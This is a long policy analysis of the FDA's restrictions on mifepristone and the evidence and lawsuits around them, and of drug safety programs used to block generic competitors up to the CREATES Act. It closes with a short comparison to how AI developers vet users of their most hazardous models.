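The FDA ended the clozapine registry after a public vote, and nearly everyone involved wanted more patients to get the drug. Many of the people arguing over mifepristone's restrictions disagree about whether anyone should take it at all. Mifepristone blocks progesterone, a hormone that sustains pregnancy, and a second drug, misoprostol, then makes the uterus contract and empty. The two drugs together are the most common method of abortion in the United States.

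### From three office visits to none

The FDA approved mifepristone in September 2000 after a four-year review, compared with an average of less than 16 months for other new drugs approved that year. It used Subpart H, the regulations for drugs too dangerous for ordinary sale. Under the 2005 version of the *Patient Agreement*, a woman confirmed that she believed she was no more than 49 days pregnant. She took mifepristone in her provider's office and returned two days later to take misoprostol there. At a third visit, about two weeks after the first, the provider checked that the abortion was complete.

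The program became a REMS in June 2011 with little change in substance. According to FDA (2022), it required prescriber certification, dispensing only in certain health care settings under a certified prescriber's supervision, and a signed patient agreement.

In 2016 the FDA cut the dose of mifepristone by two-thirds, extended the limit for its use to 70 days of pregnancy and let patients take misoprostol at home. Many clinics already prescribed the drugs this way, and their results supplied much of the evidence for the change.

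During the pandemic the FDA relaxed testing rules for isotretinoin and clozapine but still made mifepristone patients collect the pill in person. A federal judge suspended that requirement in July 2020. The agency took the case to the Supreme Court, which let it enforce the rule again in January 2021. In April, under a new president, the FDA stopped enforcing it. That December it decided to drop the rule permanently, and it wrote the change into the REMS in January 2023. A certification system for pharmacies replaced in-person dispensing (Contemporary OB/GYN, 2026).

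| Rule | 2000 | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest use | 49 days of pregnancy | 70 days | 70 days |
| Who may prescribe | Doctors | Any certified provider whose license allows it | Same |
| Where patients get the pill | Clinic, office or hospital | Same | Also from certified pharmacies, including by mail |
| Required visits | Three | One | None |
| What prescribers must report | Deaths and other serious events | Deaths | Deaths |

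According to the REMS document that the generic manufacturer GenBioPro (2026) filed in court, prescribers must be able to date a pregnancy and recognize an ectopic one, which grows outside the uterus, to be certified. They must also be able to treat severe bleeding surgically or have arranged for someone else to do it, and they must ensure that patients can reach a hospital equipped for transfusions.

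A pharmacy must verify that the prescriber is certified and record the lot number of each package. According to Pharmacy Times (2026), the pharmacist must ask the prescriber whether the drug is still appropriate if the patient will receive it more than four days after the prescription arrives. The program has no patient registry and requires no test result before a sale, so it is much less demanding than the one for lenalidomide.

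The 2023 rules changed how patients get mifepristone. By the end of 2024, about a quarter of American abortions took place through telehealth, according to the Society of Family Planning. Drug Topics (2026) reports that retail pharmacies filled about 61 percent of prescriptions in the 11 states where abortion is legal but telehealth is restricted.

### Complication rates before and after the changes

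*Mifepristone*, an account of the drug's early development, describes the first large American trial, which enrolled 2,121 women at 17 centers. The drugs ended the pregnancy in 92 percent of women less than 49 days pregnant but only 77 percent of those at 57 to 63 days. Between 2 and 4 percent needed hospital care, surgery or intravenous fluids. These results supported the original 49-day limit.

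The later limit came with a better regimen, which used less mifepristone and more misoprostol. In a trial of 629 women summarized by NEJM Clinician, it succeeded in 93.5 percent of women at 57 to 63 days and 92.8 percent at 64 to 70 days, which is about the old regimen's success rate in the seventh week.

Deaths among patients who take mifepristone are very rare. By the end of 2024 the FDA had received reports of 36 deaths among about 7.5 million American patients since 2000, including deaths that the drug may not have caused. The low number of other injuries reported since 2016 is weak evidence of safety, because prescribers have had to report only deaths since then. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and Louisiana, rightly made this criticism in 2023. Studies that follow patients directly provide better evidence.

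The best test of ending in-person dispensing comes from Britain, which allowed telemedicine abortion early in the pandemic. Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared 22,158 patients treated in the two months before the change with 29,984 treated in the months after it. About 60 percent of the later group had no ultrasound or in-person visit before receiving the drugs. Serious adverse events occurred in 0.04 percent of the earlier group and 0.02 percent of the later one. For pregnancies up to 12 weeks, a Cochrane review also found little or no difference between telemedicine and clinic care in blood transfusions or emergency visits (Hussein 2026, *Telemedicine Services for Medical Abortion*).

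The American evidence is smaller and less independent than the number of studies suggests. ANSIRH (2024), a research group at the University of California, San Francisco, found 11 studies that covered dispensing without a clinician present, but set aside four because they largely counted the same patients as others. *Mail-Order Pharmacy Dispensing of Mifepristone for Medication Abortion After In-Person Screening* (Grossman, Raifman and Morris, 2024) followed about 500 abortions between 2020 and 2022. Serious adverse events occurred in 0.6 percent, and the researchers linked none of them to the mail-order service. Because a clinician had already seen every patient in person, the study tested mail delivery but not video consultation.

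Opponents of mailing the drug worry most about ectopic pregnancy. Mifepristone doesn't treat it, and a patient could mistake the pain and bleeding of a rupture for the normal effects of the pills. An ultrasound would usually detect an ectopic pregnancy. Among nearly 3,800 American patients whom clinicians screened by medical history alone, four needed treatment for an ectopic pregnancy, and nine turned out to have been more than 70 days pregnant. About 0.5 percent had major adverse events, though the researchers lost track of a quarter of the patients. The danger is real but small, and the old rules didn't remove it, because the FDA never required an ultrasound.

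### Canada's ordinary prescriptions

Canada began selling mifepristone in January 2017 with restrictions much like the American ones. By November, its regulator had dropped the requirements for special training, registration and dispensing by doctors. Any doctor or nurse practitioner could then prescribe the drug, and any pharmacy could dispense it.

Schummers and colleagues (2022) used Ontario's health records to compare 195,183 abortions from before mifepristone was available with 84,032 from after the restrictions ended. The share of abortions done with drugs rose from 2.2 to 31.4 percent. Severe adverse events occurred in 0.03 percent of all abortions before and 0.04 percent after, and complications of any kind stayed at about 0.7 percent. The number of abortions continued to fall, but more slowly than predicted from the earlier trend.

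The study is good evidence that a health system can treat mifepristone as an ordinary prescription drug without a visible rise in harm, but weaker evidence about what the American restrictions add. Almost no mifepristone was used in the earlier period, so the study compared mostly surgical abortion with a mixture of the two methods, rather than restricted pills with unrestricted ones. Canada also required an ultrasound until April 2019, and Ontario's public insurance makes follow-up care easier to get than in much of the United States.

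### The claim that one in ten women is harmed

In April 2025 the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, published an analysis of insurance claims for 865,727 medication abortions between 2017 and 2023. It counted a serious adverse event within 45 days in 10.93 percent of the abortions. Because the drug's label gives a rate below 0.5 percent, The Federalist (2026) states that the risk is at least 22 times higher than the FDA and the manufacturer claim.

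Most of the gap probably comes from what the analysts counted. Their list included emergency room visits, follow-up surgery to complete the abortion, and ectopic pregnancies, which the drug does not cause. The rate depends heavily on such choices. In a 2015 study of claims from California's Medicaid program, Upadhyay and colleagues found complications of any kind after 5.2 percent of medication abortions, but major ones, meaning those that led to a hospital stay, surgery or a transfusion, after 0.31 percent. Most of the other complications were incomplete abortions or minor problems.

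The think tank's defenders reply that insurance claims cover far more patients than clinical trials do, including those who go to a different hospital and never tell the clinic. This is a real advantage, but the report did not identify its database or go through peer review, so outsiders can't check how it separated hemorrhage from the heavy bleeding that every patient should expect. *The War on Mifepristone* (2025), from the Guttmacher Institute, a research group that supports abortion rights, classes such work as "junk science". Even if the 10.93 percent figure were right, it would not show that the 2023 rules were at fault, because the analysis did not compare women who got the pills in person with women who got them by mail.

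An earlier claims study had similar problems. Studnicki and colleagues (2021), most of them affiliated with anti-abortion organizations, reported a steep rise in emergency visits after medication abortion among Medicaid patients. Visits for any reason are a poor measure of injury, since some patients go for reassurance or an unrelated problem. The publisher, Sage, retracted the paper in February 2024, citing undeclared conflicts of interest and flaws in the analysis. The researchers rejected both reasons.

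### A randomized trial of the patient agreement

Pharmacy certification is hard to test in a trial, but researchers can randomize when a patient reads a form. A team led by Daniel Grossman did this at clinics in California, Colorado, Illinois, Kansas and Minnesota between January and October 2025, according to a copy of the registry record on Syfrah (2026).

All 637 patients in the trial received the clinic's usual counseling and the FDA's medication guide. Half then answered 12 questions before seeing the patient agreement, and the other half answered them after reading and signing it. Four questions were about when to seek medical care, three were about how well the drugs work, and the rest were about how to take them, serious risks and side effects.

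The two groups were equally knowledgeable, according to RAPS's *Mifepristone study highlights need for more transparency, data collection*. The results appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on October 19, 2026.

O'Bannon (2026), an opponent of abortion, objects in *The Abortion Industry Doesn't Care if Women Die From Abortion Pills* that the questions gave away their answers. When asked whether to contact a health care provider about a possible infection, 590 of 592 patients answered correctly. He has a point about that question, because when nearly everyone answers correctly, the results can't show whether a form helped. But they also mean that patients knew this before signing and could learn almost nothing about it from the form.

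The result applies best to clinics that already counsel patients well. It is weaker evidence about patients who order pills after filling in a web form, or about what patients remember at home two days later. The team also registered the trial in May 2026, seven months after it ended, so readers can't confirm that the researchers chose their measures in advance.

There is some evidence that patients leave with gaps in their knowledge. *Seeking HELP beyond the pill* (Tsulukidze, Di Cicco and colleagues, 2026) studied how women described the information they received, starting with stories posted online. Two of the seven researchers, Tessa Longbons Cox and Ingrid Skop, are from the anti-abortion Charlotte Lozier Institute. According to The Federalist, about 30 percent of the women reported more bleeding than they had expected. People with bad experiences are more likely to post about them,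 so the true share may be much lower. These women should have received the same agreement form, so the gaps in their knowledge are a reason to improve counseling and hardly support the form.

### Lawsuits to tighten the rules

In November 2022 a group of anti-abortion doctors sued the FDA in Texas. The following April a federal judge suspended mifepristone's approval. The Fifth Circuit would have left the approval in place but reversed the changes of 2016 and 2021. In June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw the case out because the doctors lacked standing, the right to sue, which requires a concrete injury. They did not prescribe mifepristone, and the Court considered it too speculative that other doctors' prescriptions would harm them. The Court did not decide whether the FDA had been right to loosen the rules.

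States have tried to show the injury that the doctors could not. Louisiana, which bans nearly all abortions, argues that the 2023 rules let out-of-state prescribers get around its ban by mail and leave its Medicaid program paying for the women who are hospitalized. Its co-plaintiff says her boyfriend ordered the pills and pressured her into taking them. Handing over the pill in a clinic would make this form of diversion harder, though not impossible.

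On April 7, 2026, a federal judge in Louisiana refused to restore the in-person dispensing requirement and paused the case until the FDA finished its own review. A Fifth Circuit panel then sided with Louisiana, and by May 6 the dispute had reached the Supreme Court (KFF, *Louisiana v. FDA*, 2026). The justices blocked the Fifth Circuit's ruling while the case continues, so patients can still get the drug by mail. In September, another three-judge Fifth Circuit panel questioned whether Louisiana had standing (Perrone, *FDA says its safety review of abortion pill will continue*, 2026). The Supreme Court's order keeps the present rules in force until the justices see the case again, whatever that panel decides.

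### Lawsuits to loosen the rules

Doctors and clinics on the other side argue that the FDA broke the REMS statute by keeping restrictions the drug doesn't need. A doctor in Hawaii first sued in 2017. In October 2025 a federal judge there ordered the FDA to reconsider the 2023 rules.

Robert Ballou, a federal judge in Virginia, also ruled against the FDA's restrictions on July 23, 2026, in a case brought by the clinic network Whole Woman's Health Alliance. Talking Points Memo's *Federal Judge Rules That FDA’s Mifepristone Restrictions Are Excessive, Unscientific and Unlawful* quotes his comparison with penicillin, which has no REMS and kills about 2 in every 100,000 patients, compared with 0.65 for medication abortion. Ballou also pointed out that in 2012 the FDA approved mifepristone for Cushing's syndrome, a hormone disorder, at a higher dose and for longer use, without a REMS.

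The comparison with penicillin is stronger than the comparison with Cushing's syndrome. Most complications of a medication abortion arise because the uterus bleeds or fails to empty, and these are not risks for someone taking mifepristone for Cushing's. But the Cushing's example makes it hard to argue that the drug itself is unusually toxic.

Ballou sent the 2023 rules back to the FDA. Together, the two rulings require the agency to do several things it had not done, as it acknowledged in its *Federal Defendants' Status Report* (2026). It must weigh the six statutory factors, which it had thought did not apply when it modified an existing REMS, compare mifepristone with drugs of similar risk, and read studies it had left out. If it considers imposing binding restrictions, it must also take into account the views of patients, providers and pharmacists.

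Three American societies of obstetricians and family-planning specialists want the same outcome without a lawsuit. Their *Citizen Petition* (ACOG, SMFM and SFP, 2025) asks the FDA to remove all three remaining requirements, or at least to add none. Other petitioners have asked the agency to bring back in-person dispensing.

### The FDA's review

In September 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner, announced a review of the REMS in reply to a letter from 22 state attorneys general. The FDA told the Louisiana court in October 2026 that it expected results from its safety study by mid-December and would finish evaluating them by March 2027. It will then decide whether to change the REMS.

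The study uses Sentinel, the insurance data system that the FDA also used for clozapine. It compares about 100,000 women who took mifepristone with a comparison group of about 100,000, adjusting for differences between the groups. The FDA names surgical abortion up to 70 days of pregnancy as one comparison. A separate analysis searches the data for unexpected side effects.

Groups of this size are large enough to show small differences in complication rates. If serious complications occurred in 0.5 percent of one group, a rate of 0.6 percent in the other would probably be distinguishable from chance. The groups are too small to compare death rates, because at Ballou's figure fewer than one death would be expected among the women who took the drug.

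The bigger problem is that the FDA can't resolve the dispute over in-person dispensing by comparing mifepristone with surgery. Drugs leave more abortions incomplete than surgery does, so mifepristone will probably look worse on some measures however patients obtain it. The FDA would need to compare women who got the pill in a clinic with women who got it by mail, and its report to the court describes no such comparison. Insurance records also omit patients who pay for mailed pills themselves. The agency says it is also gathering data outside Sentinel, which could help.

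Neither side trusts the timetable. *FDA Expects To Draft Mifepristone Safety Review Next Year* (The Tablet, 2026) reports that anti-abortion groups called the timetable insufficient. Talking Points Memo, a left-leaning outlet, cites a report that Makary had the study delayed until after the November midterm elections. That month, *RFK Promotes Activist Who Called Mifepristone ‘High-Risk’ as FDA Weighs Restrictions* (Henderson, 2026) reports, Kennedy promoted Natalie Dodson, who had called mifepristone "high-risk". Dodson used to work at the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the think tank that produced the one-in-ten figure.

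### Which changes were political

Opponents of abortion see the loosening of restrictions on mifepristone as political. They point out that the FDA approved the drug under President Clinton, relaxed the rules under President Obama and dropped in-person dispensing under President Biden. They also argue that Subpart H was meant for serious illnesses and that pregnancy is not an illness. Kennedy and Makary wrote that the earlier decisions suffered from a "lack of adequate consideration".

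Supporters of abortion rights think the restrictions are politically motivated. They argue that a drug with so few deaths should not need a REMS when riskier drugs do not have one. They also object that the FDA went to the Supreme Court during a pandemic to make patients collect in person a pill they could take at home. They believe the current review is a search for a reason to tighten the rules.

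The FDA's internal records favor the second account, at least up to 2023. *The US Food and Drug Administration's Regulation of Mifepristone* (Dilek et al., 2026) draws on 5,239 pages of them and finds that the agency generally followed its scientists, whose recommendations showed no ideological bias. *Politics, Science, and the Future of FDA Drug Regulation* (Ramachandran and Morten, 2026), a commentary on the study, points out that political appointees overruled the staff twice, both times keeping a restriction that the scientists considered unnecessary.

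The first of these decisions came in 2016, when Obama's FDA commissioner, Robert Califf, kept the patient agreement that the staff wanted to drop. Party politics alone does not explain that decision. The second came in 2020, when the Trump administration insisted on in-person dispensing. The files are limited as evidence, because officials who know a court may read their memos write them carefully. Still, they make it hard to argue that the Biden administration forced the 2021 change on unwilling scientists.

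The dispute shows a drawback of letting an agency adjust a program without new legislation. The FDA used that freedom to ease the clozapine and CAR-T rules as evidence accumulated. It could also use it to restore in-person dispensing of mifepristone in 2027, and a later administration could remove the requirement again. Rules on access to AI models could change even faster, because they rarely rest on a statute. The REMS law does require the FDA to give safety reasons, and judges can reject bad ones, but the Hawaii case took eight years to produce an order that the agency reconsider.

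The requirement to give safety reasons also distorts the argument. The statutory test is whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, so the beliefs that abortion is wrong or that women have a right to it don't count. Both sides therefore argue about complication rates, although few people on either side would change their minds about abortion if the true rate turned out to be twice as high.

Ramachandran and Morten want the FDA to present its evidence to a public advisory committee and release its internal documents without waiting for requests. Neither step would stop an administration determined to change the rules, but outsiders could see within weeks, instead of years, whether it had overruled the FDA's scientists.

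## Restricted distribution as a barrier to generic competition

Some supporters of mifepristone's restrictions oppose abortion. For several other drugs, the seller has had a commercial reason to favor restrictions, because a safety program that controls who can buy a drug can also keep it from a competitor that wants to copy it.

### Why a generic maker needs the original

Under a 1984 law, a generic maker can rely on the trials the brand-name company has already run. It only has to show that its version is bioequivalent, meaning about the same amount of the active ingredient reaches the bloodstream at about the same speed. To do this, it must test the two products against each other. That typically takes up to 5,000 doses of the original, according to a statement by Gottlieb quoted in *Behind schedule, FDA releases guidance describing process for obtaining access* (Gaffney, 2022).

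Generic makers often buy the brand-name samples they need for testing from wholesalers, but wholesalers don't stock drugs that go only to a few certified pharmacies. The FDA's *How To Obtain a Covered Product Authorization* (2022) describes how some brand-name companies refused to sell directly, set terms the buyer could not meet, or limited what pharmacies and wholesalers could sell for testing. The 2007 REMS statute forbade companies to use safety restrictions to block generics, but it gave generic makers no right to sue, and the FDA had no power to order a sale.

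### Clozapine and its compulsory blood tests

The first big dispute of this kind was over blood tests for patients taking clozapine. When Sandoz, later part of Novartis, launched the drug in the United States in 1990, it charged about $9,000 a year per patient. The price included weekly blood monitoring by Sandoz's contractors, and patients could not buy the drug separately. State hospitals and the Department of Veterans Affairs could do the tests in their own laboratories, and many patients could not afford the package.

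Antitrust lawyers call this tying, which means that a company with a monopoly on one product makes customers buy a second. More than 20 states sued, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its own case. Sandoz began selling the drug separately in 1991 and later settled. The FTC's order barred it from requiring its own monitoring service again. Sandoz also had to give future generic makers information about patients who had reacted badly to clozapine, which they would need to keep those patients off the drug.

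Sandoz had a good safety reason to require blood tests, but not to require that its own contractors do them. The "no blood, no drug" rule continued after 1991 with other laboratories doing the work.

### Celgene and five years of letters

Mylan, a generic drug company, began work on a copy of thalidomide in 2003 and found that wholesalers could not supply the drug, because Celgene sold it only through its restricted distribution program, S.T.E.P.S. The table is based on Mylan's account, as summarized in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Mylan Pharmaceuticals v. Celgene Corporation* (2014). The judge had to assume at that stage of the case that the account was true.

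| Date | What happened, according to Mylan |
|---|---|
| October 2004 | Mylan asks for samples through an intermediary |
| June 2005 | Celgene replies that it does not deal with intermediaries |
| December 2005 | Celgene tells Mylan that the FDA would have to agree first |
| September 2007 | The FDA calls Mylan's study protocols "acceptable" |
| January 2008 | Celgene still refuses and asks for ten categories of information |
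| April 2009 | The companies agree on how Mylan would cover Celgene's legal liability |
| June 2009 | Celgene asks for more documents about Mylan's insurance |

Mylan gave up on thalidomide and had a similar experience with lenalidomide. In July 2013, the FDA told Mylan that its lenalidomide protocols were adequate. In March 2014, Mylan sent Celgene a signed promise to cover its liability, and Celgene asked for eight more categories of information. Mylan sued the next month.

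American companies can usually refuse to do business with a competitor. The Supreme Court has allowed narrow exceptions, chiefly where a monopolist without a normal business reason gives up profitable sales to weaken a rival. Celgene argued that this exception did not apply because it had never sold to Mylan, and that its patents entitled it to withhold the drugs. The FTC (2014) told the court that misusing a restricted distribution program to impede generics could violate antitrust law.

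Judge Esther Salas let Mylan's monopolization claims against Celgene proceed. According to the law firm Carlson Caspers' *A Duty to Deal*, hers was at least the third ruling to find that a brand-name company might have to sell samples. In 2018 Celgene asked her to decide the case without a trial, and Saiber (2018), one of Mylan's law firms, announced that Mylan had defeated the request. Actelion, another drug company, later cited the decision in its own defense, which suggests that Celgene won some points. Mylan and Celgene settled in 2019, so no jury decided whether Celgene's concerns were genuine.

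It is hard to tell how much the refusals delayed cheaper lenalidomide. Another generic maker, Natco, applied for approval in 2010 without Mylan's difficulty getting samples, but Celgene sued it over patents. Under their settlement, Natco's version went on sale only in March 2022, in limited quantities. Mylan might have faced the same wait even if Celgene had sent samples promptly. A federal judge dismissed insurers' claims over the delay of generic thalidomide and lenalidomide in June 2024, though only "for now", according to Law360's *In re Revlimid & Thalomid Purchaser Antitrust Litigation*.

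### Actelion's bosentan

The evidence against Actelion is stronger because it includes internal company documents that came out in the case. In June 2010, generic drug makers began asking for samples of bosentan, which Actelion sold as Tracleer. They offered to pay the market price and follow the safety rules, but Actelion refused. In 2012 it asked a court to declare that it did not have to sell to them. It later settled and agreed to supply some of the companies. The patent on Tracleer expired in November 2015, but generic versions did not arrive until 2019.

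In November 2018, before any generic version of Tracleer was on sale, a health plan for federal employees sued Actelion on behalf of those who had paid for the drug since its patent expired. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland refused to end the case before trial in *Government Employees Health Association v. Actelion Pharmaceuticals Ltd* (2024). The judge cited an internal presentation that listed "regulatory requirements" among the ways to protect a product after it lost exclusivity. Actelion had also given samples to academic researchers without making them follow the REMS, and had told the generic maker Apotex that its right to refuse "is not premised on the existence of the Tracleer REMS".

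Johnson & Johnson, which now owns Actelion, agreed to pay $65 million shortly before the trial was due to start in March 2026. The court preliminarily approved the settlement on March 13, according to Cohen Milstein (2026), a law firm for the buyers.

### Whether the safety concerns were genuine

Celgene had unusually good reasons to be careful. If a volunteer in Mylan's study had become pregnant, injuries to the baby could have led to lawsuits against both companies and damaged public trust in the drug, even if only Mylan was at fault. Companies could also cite the wording of their programs. Actelion's expert, for example, testified that the bosentan REMS contained no exception for testing by generic makers.

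Pink Sheet reports that the FDA answered the objection about the rules by issuing letters stating that, in appropriate circumstances, a brand-name company could sell to a particular generic maker for testing without violating the REMS. The agency also reviewed the generic makers' plans for protecting volunteers. These studies are usually small and use healthy people, so a company testing thalidomide can exclude anyone who could become pregnant. According to the complaint by the Government Employees Health Association, the FDA approved Apotex's safety protocols for testing bosentan a second time, and Actelion still refused to sell.

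The letters did not settle who would pay if something went wrong. The FDA had judged the study protocols and had no reason to judge Mylan's insurance, so Celgene could reasonably ask about that insurance once. New questions after the two companies had agreed on liability are much harder to justify. Celgene had also done business with research organizations and other generic makers, according to Salas's ruling. Actelion's gifts to academics hurt its case more, because a pregnant volunteer in a university study would have been in just as much danger.

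Still, the FDA could not force a company to act on its letters. In January 2008, four months after the FDA accepted Mylan's thalidomide protocols, Celgene replied that its concerns were "independent of FDA's regulatory oversight".

### Stalled talks on a shared system

A generic maker could face a second delay after it got its samples. Until 2019, the U.S. Code normally required a brand-name drug and its generics to use a single shared system for their ETASU. The companies had to agree on a database, a budget and responsibility for mistakes. The brand-name company had the market to itself until the talks ended, so it lost nothing if they dragged on.

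In 2012 the FDA told the makers of buprenorphine products for addiction to develop a shared REMS. Generic makers accused Reckitt Benckiser, which sold the brand Suboxone, of pretending to cooperate while delaying the work. The FDA resolved the dispute in February 2013 by approving generic tablets with a REMS separate from Reckitt's. The law allowed the FDA to waive the sharing requirement if the burden of sharing outweighed the benefit.

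When buyers sued, a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled in December 2014 that Reckitt had no duty to cooperate with its rivals because it had not done business with them before. Less than three weeks later, Salas found Celgene's case different, partly because the Suboxone program had not stopped anyone from getting samples. Reckitt's former drug business later paid more than $500 million to settle suits, but those suits were mainly about moving patients from tablets to a patented film before generic tablets arrived.

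Stalling is harder to prove than a refusal to sell, because companies negotiating in good faith also disagree about costs and liability. Some caution about shared databases is also sensible, as the failures of the clozapine and isotretinoin systems showed.

### Patents on the safety program

Some companies patented the safety program itself, so a generic maker that had to match the program could be accused of infringement. Celgene held patents on methods of distributing a dangerous drug through registered doctors, pharmacies and patients. The patent office found nearly all of the patents' claims obvious in 2016, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, agreed in 2019.

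Jazz Pharmaceuticals used a similar patent to delay a rival. Jazz sells sodium oxybate, a treatment for narcolepsy that people have also used to drug and rape others. It distributed the drug through one central pharmacy and patented a computer system that checked prescriptions for signs of abuse. It then listed the patent in the Orange Book, the FDA's register of drug patents. A rival must address a listed patent in its application, and if the brand-name company sues promptly, the FDA generally can't approve the rival's product for up to 30 months.

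Avadel had developed a version of sodium oxybate that patients take once a night instead of twice. The FDA gave it tentative approval in July 2022 but could not give final approval because of Jazz's patent. In February 2023 the Federal Circuit ordered Jazz to remove the patent from the register. Companies may list only patents on a drug or on a method of using it, and the judges held that Jazz's patent covered a computer system. Avadel got final approval that May.

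The ruling came late, since the patent's protection was due to end in June 2023. It should help later applicants more than it helped Avadel, because it stops companies from using a patent on a safety system to get an automatic delay. Companies can still obtain such patents and sue for infringement.

### Daraprim and restrictions without a REMS

A company can restrict distribution without a safety program. Daraprim treats toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that can be fatal to people with weak immune systems. The drug dates from the 1950s and was off patent when Martin Shkreli's company, Turing Pharmaceuticals, bought the American rights in August 2015. Turing raised the price from less than $20 a pill to $750.

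Such a price would normally attract competitors, but Turing's contracts barred distributors from selling to generic makers, and limits on the number of bottles per customer made it hard for those makers to collect enough for testing. The company also signed exclusive deals with suppliers of the active ingredient and paid distributors to withhold sales data that rivals could have used to judge the size of the market. The FDA did not approve the first generic version until February 2020.

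The FTC and seven states sued. In January 2022, after a trial, Judge Denise Cote ordered Shkreli to pay $64.6 million, her estimate of the excess profits from the scheme, and banned him from the drug industry for life. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2024.

Pink Sheet reports that a generic maker accused Actelion of restricting Zavesca, a drug for a rare inherited disease, in the same way as Daraprim and also without a REMS. Repealing every REMS would not have solved the problem. A REMS gives a company a more respectable reason to refuse to supply generic makers, but it also involves a regulator that can examine that reason. Turing did not need anyone's approval for its restrictions, and AI developers have similar freedom when they choose which firms get access.

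### What the delays cost buyers

The best-known estimate comes from a study funded and published by the Association for Accessible Medicines (2014), the generic makers' trade group. It put the lost savings at $5.4 billion a year, including $1.8 billion for the federal government. The study took drugs that generic companies said they could not get for testing and estimated what buyers would have saved if generics had won their usual share of sales at their usual discount. The estimate is probably too high, because the companies reported the problem themselves and patents or manufacturing difficulties might have kept some of their products off the market anyway.

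The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a law against these tactics would save the federal government $3.9 billion over ten years, according to the hospital association AHA (2019) and the consumer group Public Citizen. That is about $0.4 billion a year, less than a quarter of the trade group's federal figure. The two estimates measure different things, because the budget office counted only the savings it expected from the bill.

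Bosentan cost about $100,000 per patient a year, according to *$65M Settlement Preliminarily Approved* (2026) by Hagens Berman, another of the buyers' law firms. At that price, the $65 million settlement would pay for a year's treatment for about 650 people.

### The CREATES Act

Congress passed the Creating and Restoring Equal Access to Equivalent Samples (CREATES) Act in December 2019. It covers drugs with and without a REMS, so it would have applied to Daraprim as well as thalidomide.

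The Act, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, lets a generic maker sue if a company will not sell it enough of a drug for testing. The generic maker must first send a written request to a named corporate officer. The company then has 31 days to deliver, at no more than the wholesale list price and with no extra conditions.

If the drug has ETASU, the generic maker also needs an authorization from the FDA, which has 120 days to respond. For studies in people, the generic maker must show that its protections are comparable to those in the REMS. The 31 days start once the brand-name company has both the request and a copy of the authorization. If the FDA decides promptly, the process takes about five months. Celgene and Mylan once took about that long to complete a single exchange of letters.

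The Act addresses the arguments Celgene and Actelion made. The authorization must state that the sale will not violate the REMS, and the brand-name company is not liable if the generic maker fails to follow adequate safeguards.

A company that gets sued has three defenses:

- It was not making or marketing the drug and had no access to any stock.
- It sells through wholesalers without restricting sales to generic makers, and they have enough of the drug at a fair price.
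- It offered to sell enough on the required terms within 14 days, or 20 days for a drug with ETASU, and the generic maker did not accept in time.

If the generic maker wins, the court orders the company to supply the drug and pay the generic maker's legal costs. If the company delayed without a legitimate business justification or disobeyed the order, the court must also award the generic maker enough money to deter such conduct. The award cannot exceed the company's revenue from the drug between the end of the 31 days and the arrival of the samples.

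If a drug earns $1 billion in revenue a year and its maker delivers 100 days late, the penalty could reach about $274 million, compared with a maximum of about $15 million for a continuing violation of a REMS. Some House Republicans thought the penalty should depend on profit rather than revenue, according to Pink Sheet's *CREATES Act Has a Penalty Problem*. But a company that risked only a modest fine while keeping years of monopoly revenue would have had little reason to change.

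The Act also lets a generic maker use a separate system if its protections are comparable, and the FDA can now require a shared one only if no separate system would be adequate. The brand-name company can therefore no longer delay a rival by stalling over a shared system. However, the change may bring back the inconvenience of clozapine's six separate registries.

### Use of the Act since 2019

In the first years after the CREATES Act, the FDA issued 60 authorizations and denied two, according to Citeline's *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*. Cox (2024), in *CREATES Act unfairly tips the scales to generics*, counted only two lawsuits by December 2024, neither of them decided by a judge.

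Only one of these cases came from a generic maker. Teva sued Amicus Therapeutics in July 2021 over samples of Galafold, a drug for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder. Citeline's *Amicus' Acquiescence To Teva's Drug Supply Request Reflects Power Of CREATES Act* reports that Teva dropped the case after Amicus agreed to supply the drug.

Eisai, which sells the brand-name Alzheimer's drug Leqembi, started the other case in January 2024 by asking a court to declare that it had no obligation to a company called NewLife. Eisai alleged that NewLife planned to pass the samples to others, including some in countries that had not approved the drug, according to Mondaq. Eisai withdrew the suit after the two sides conferred, so courts have yet to decide what a company may do if it suspects diversion.

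Cox, a lawyer who thinks the Act is unconstitutional, objects that anyone can claim to be developing a generic and decide how much of the drug they need. He has a point about quantity, because the law lets the buyer judge how much it needs and sets no upper limit. He also warns that a company acting in good faith could forfeit its revenue over a missed deadline. This is less convincing, because the court must first find that the company had no legitimate reason for the delay or that it defied an order.

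Cox also reports that the generic industry considers refusals to supply samples to have almost entirely stopped, and that it credits the Act's existence for the change. The industry has little reason to play down the problem, so this is fairly good evidence that the threat of a large penalty worked. But nobody publishes how many requests companies receive or how long they take to fill them. The FDA used to list drugs that generic makers had trouble getting. It took the list down after the Act passed because, according to its *Access to Product Samples*, the list had served its purpose.

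## How AI developers vet users today

AI developers largely choose for themselves who may use their most hazardous models, whereas the CREATES Act requires drug companies to supply their rivals. During 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI built elaborate programs for choosing these users. The largest programs cover cybersecurity.

### What approval changes

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. They also run safeguard classifiers, separate software that screens requests and replies and blocks those it flags as dangerous. Neither method can reliably distinguish a hospital's security staff from a criminal who words a request the same way. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's public models therefore block most cybersecurity work, and approved customers get classifiers that block less.

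The permission applies to a single account. In September 2026, Anthropic told one company by email (*You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!*, 2026) that it would no longer block basic break-in testing by default for one named account. Any other account the company's staff used would need a separate application.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as the public Claude Fable 5.1 but has more permissive safeguards, according to an Anthropic statement quoted on bubbles.town, a personal blog. In the earlier Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over when a request involved a risky subject such as cybersecurity or biology. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*.

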